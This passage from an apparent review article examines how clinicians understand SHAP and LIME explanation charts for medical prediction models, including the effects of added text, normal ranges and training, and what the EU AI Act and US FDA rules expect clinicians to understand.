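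Hospitals that use laboratory values should therefore not expect the same gain. Lactate and creatinine are already clinical terms, so a SHAP chart of blood tests is about as clear from the start as the symptom chart eventually became. With the cachexia tool, by contrast, most of the clinicians could not connect the inputs with the disease, even though the inputs have anatomical names. Grouping them under headings such as muscle loss and fat loss might help.

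Adding text to an unchanged chart also raises ratings. In a preliminary experiment, *ContextualSHAP* tested SHAP charts with text from a language model. On average, lay readers rated the chart alone 1.55 for understandability, the chart with a generic explanation 2.64, and the chart with text adapted to the reader and the subject 3.28. The generic explanation accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. This also supports using a short introduction, since a generic explanation is easy to write once and check carefully.

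Neither experiment tested whether readers drew the right conclusions, and readers may not notice what a text leaves out. For people whom the model classified as high-risk, Fong's system picked the sentence that pushed the prediction most strongly towards psychosis risk. Someone who read only that sentence would not learn what had pushed the prediction the other way, whereas a standard SHAP chart shows both.

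In the heart disease study by Hossain and colleagues, clinicians gave 4.2 out of 5 to counterfactual sentences, such as "lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". One liked them because "I can tell the patient what to change". But the sentence describes how the model's output responds to a different cholesterol value, not what treatment would do for the patient. A bar labelled "cholesterol" can be misread in the same way, but the sentence, though clearer, can encourage the mistake more because it practically says that treatment would lower the risk.

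### Adding normal ranges

Clinicians often ask for a smaller change. A heart failure nurse in Haas's study said the SHAP chart would be complete with normal ranges. Laboratory reports already include them, so the request is reasonable and easy to meet.

Showing normal ranges on a SHAP chart could confuse people, because SHAP compares a patient with a reference group, not with the normal range. Suppose lactate is normal below 2 mmol/L and the reference patients, who are mostly very ill, average 3. In a simple linear model where higher lactate means higher risk, a patient with a lactate of 2.5 gets a bar showing reduced risk, because 2.5 is below the reference average. The chart would mark the value as abnormally high and also show it as protective. Both are correct, but a nurse could make sense of them only by knowing that they rely on different comparisons. The chart would need to show the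 reference average as well as the normal range.

Printing the reference values does not fully solve the problem either. Rago's SHAP charts showed the patient's value for each input in bold beside the healthy reference patient's value in grey, yet most participants still failed to pick the right description of the percentages.

### What training cannot supply

Another objection to relying on training is that even a perfectly trained reader cannot recover information that is missing from the chart. In the two-factor model, for example, a trained doctor would know not to subtract creatinine's bar from the patient's risk to find what the model would output if creatinine were normal. But the doctor still could not work out the correct answer from the chart, because it depends on an interaction that the bars do not show.

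The interviews suggest that clinicians often want such missing information. Ten of Rahman's 14 participants asked for actionable data such as physiological trends, nine wanted the patient's history and other context, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. One of Haas's cardiologists said they learned little from a risk of 83% alone, but would call the patient immediately if the risk rose tenfold.

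Some of this was missing from the model too. Haas's random forest learned from individual laboratory results, with no record of how they had changed, so no explanation of the model can show that a steep rise mattered. A trend line beside the SHAP bars would help the doctor assess the patient, but the doctor might then assume that the model had used the trend.

Supporters of training have two good replies. The first is that developers could supply much of the missing information by naming the reference group, stating how well LIME's surrogate fits, or showing how far each bar moves between runs. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards add several items of this kind. But each addition gives the reader more to learn, which increases the need for training.

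The other reply is that knowing what a chart leaves out is useful. Doctors routinely use tests that answer only part of a question, and they order another when they need the rest. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, lay readers rarely recognized when an explanation could not support a statement. A short lesson on that mistake might do more good than one on how to calculate Shapley values. Learners could look at a few charts and decide which of several conclusions each one supports, including that the prediction is reliable and that treating the top input would help.

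None of the studies in the table randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training, so the size of training's effect is unknown. A useful experiment would vary both the training and the chart. Some clinicians would see the standard SHAP chart, and others would see a version with a named reference group and a short text. Half of the clinicians assigned to each chart would receive a lesson first. All would then answer the same questions, including some that the chart could not answer. If clinicians did as well with the revised chart and no lesson as with the standard chart and a lesson, a hospital could use the revised chart and skip the hour-long lesson.

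### What the law expects clinicians to understand

European and American rules both refer to what the user of a medical AI system can understand, though for different purposes. The European Union's AI Act places stricter requirements on high-risk systems, which often include clinical ones. As Haas and colleagues summarize it, users must be able to interpret the output correctly and intervene when necessary. Under the Act, the people who oversee such a system are also expected to know its limitations, watch for over-reliance and be able to disregard its output. An organization that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

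The Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but it does not prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other method. A hospital could not meet this requirement just by adding a bar chart that its staff misread. Bergomi and colleagues read the Act as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users, which is more specific than its text.

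Under US law, decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that does not meet this condition can fall under the FDA's rules for devices, but it is not banned.

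A list of the most influential inputs may not be enough for such a review, since most clinicians in the cachexia interviews had one and still could not judge the prediction.
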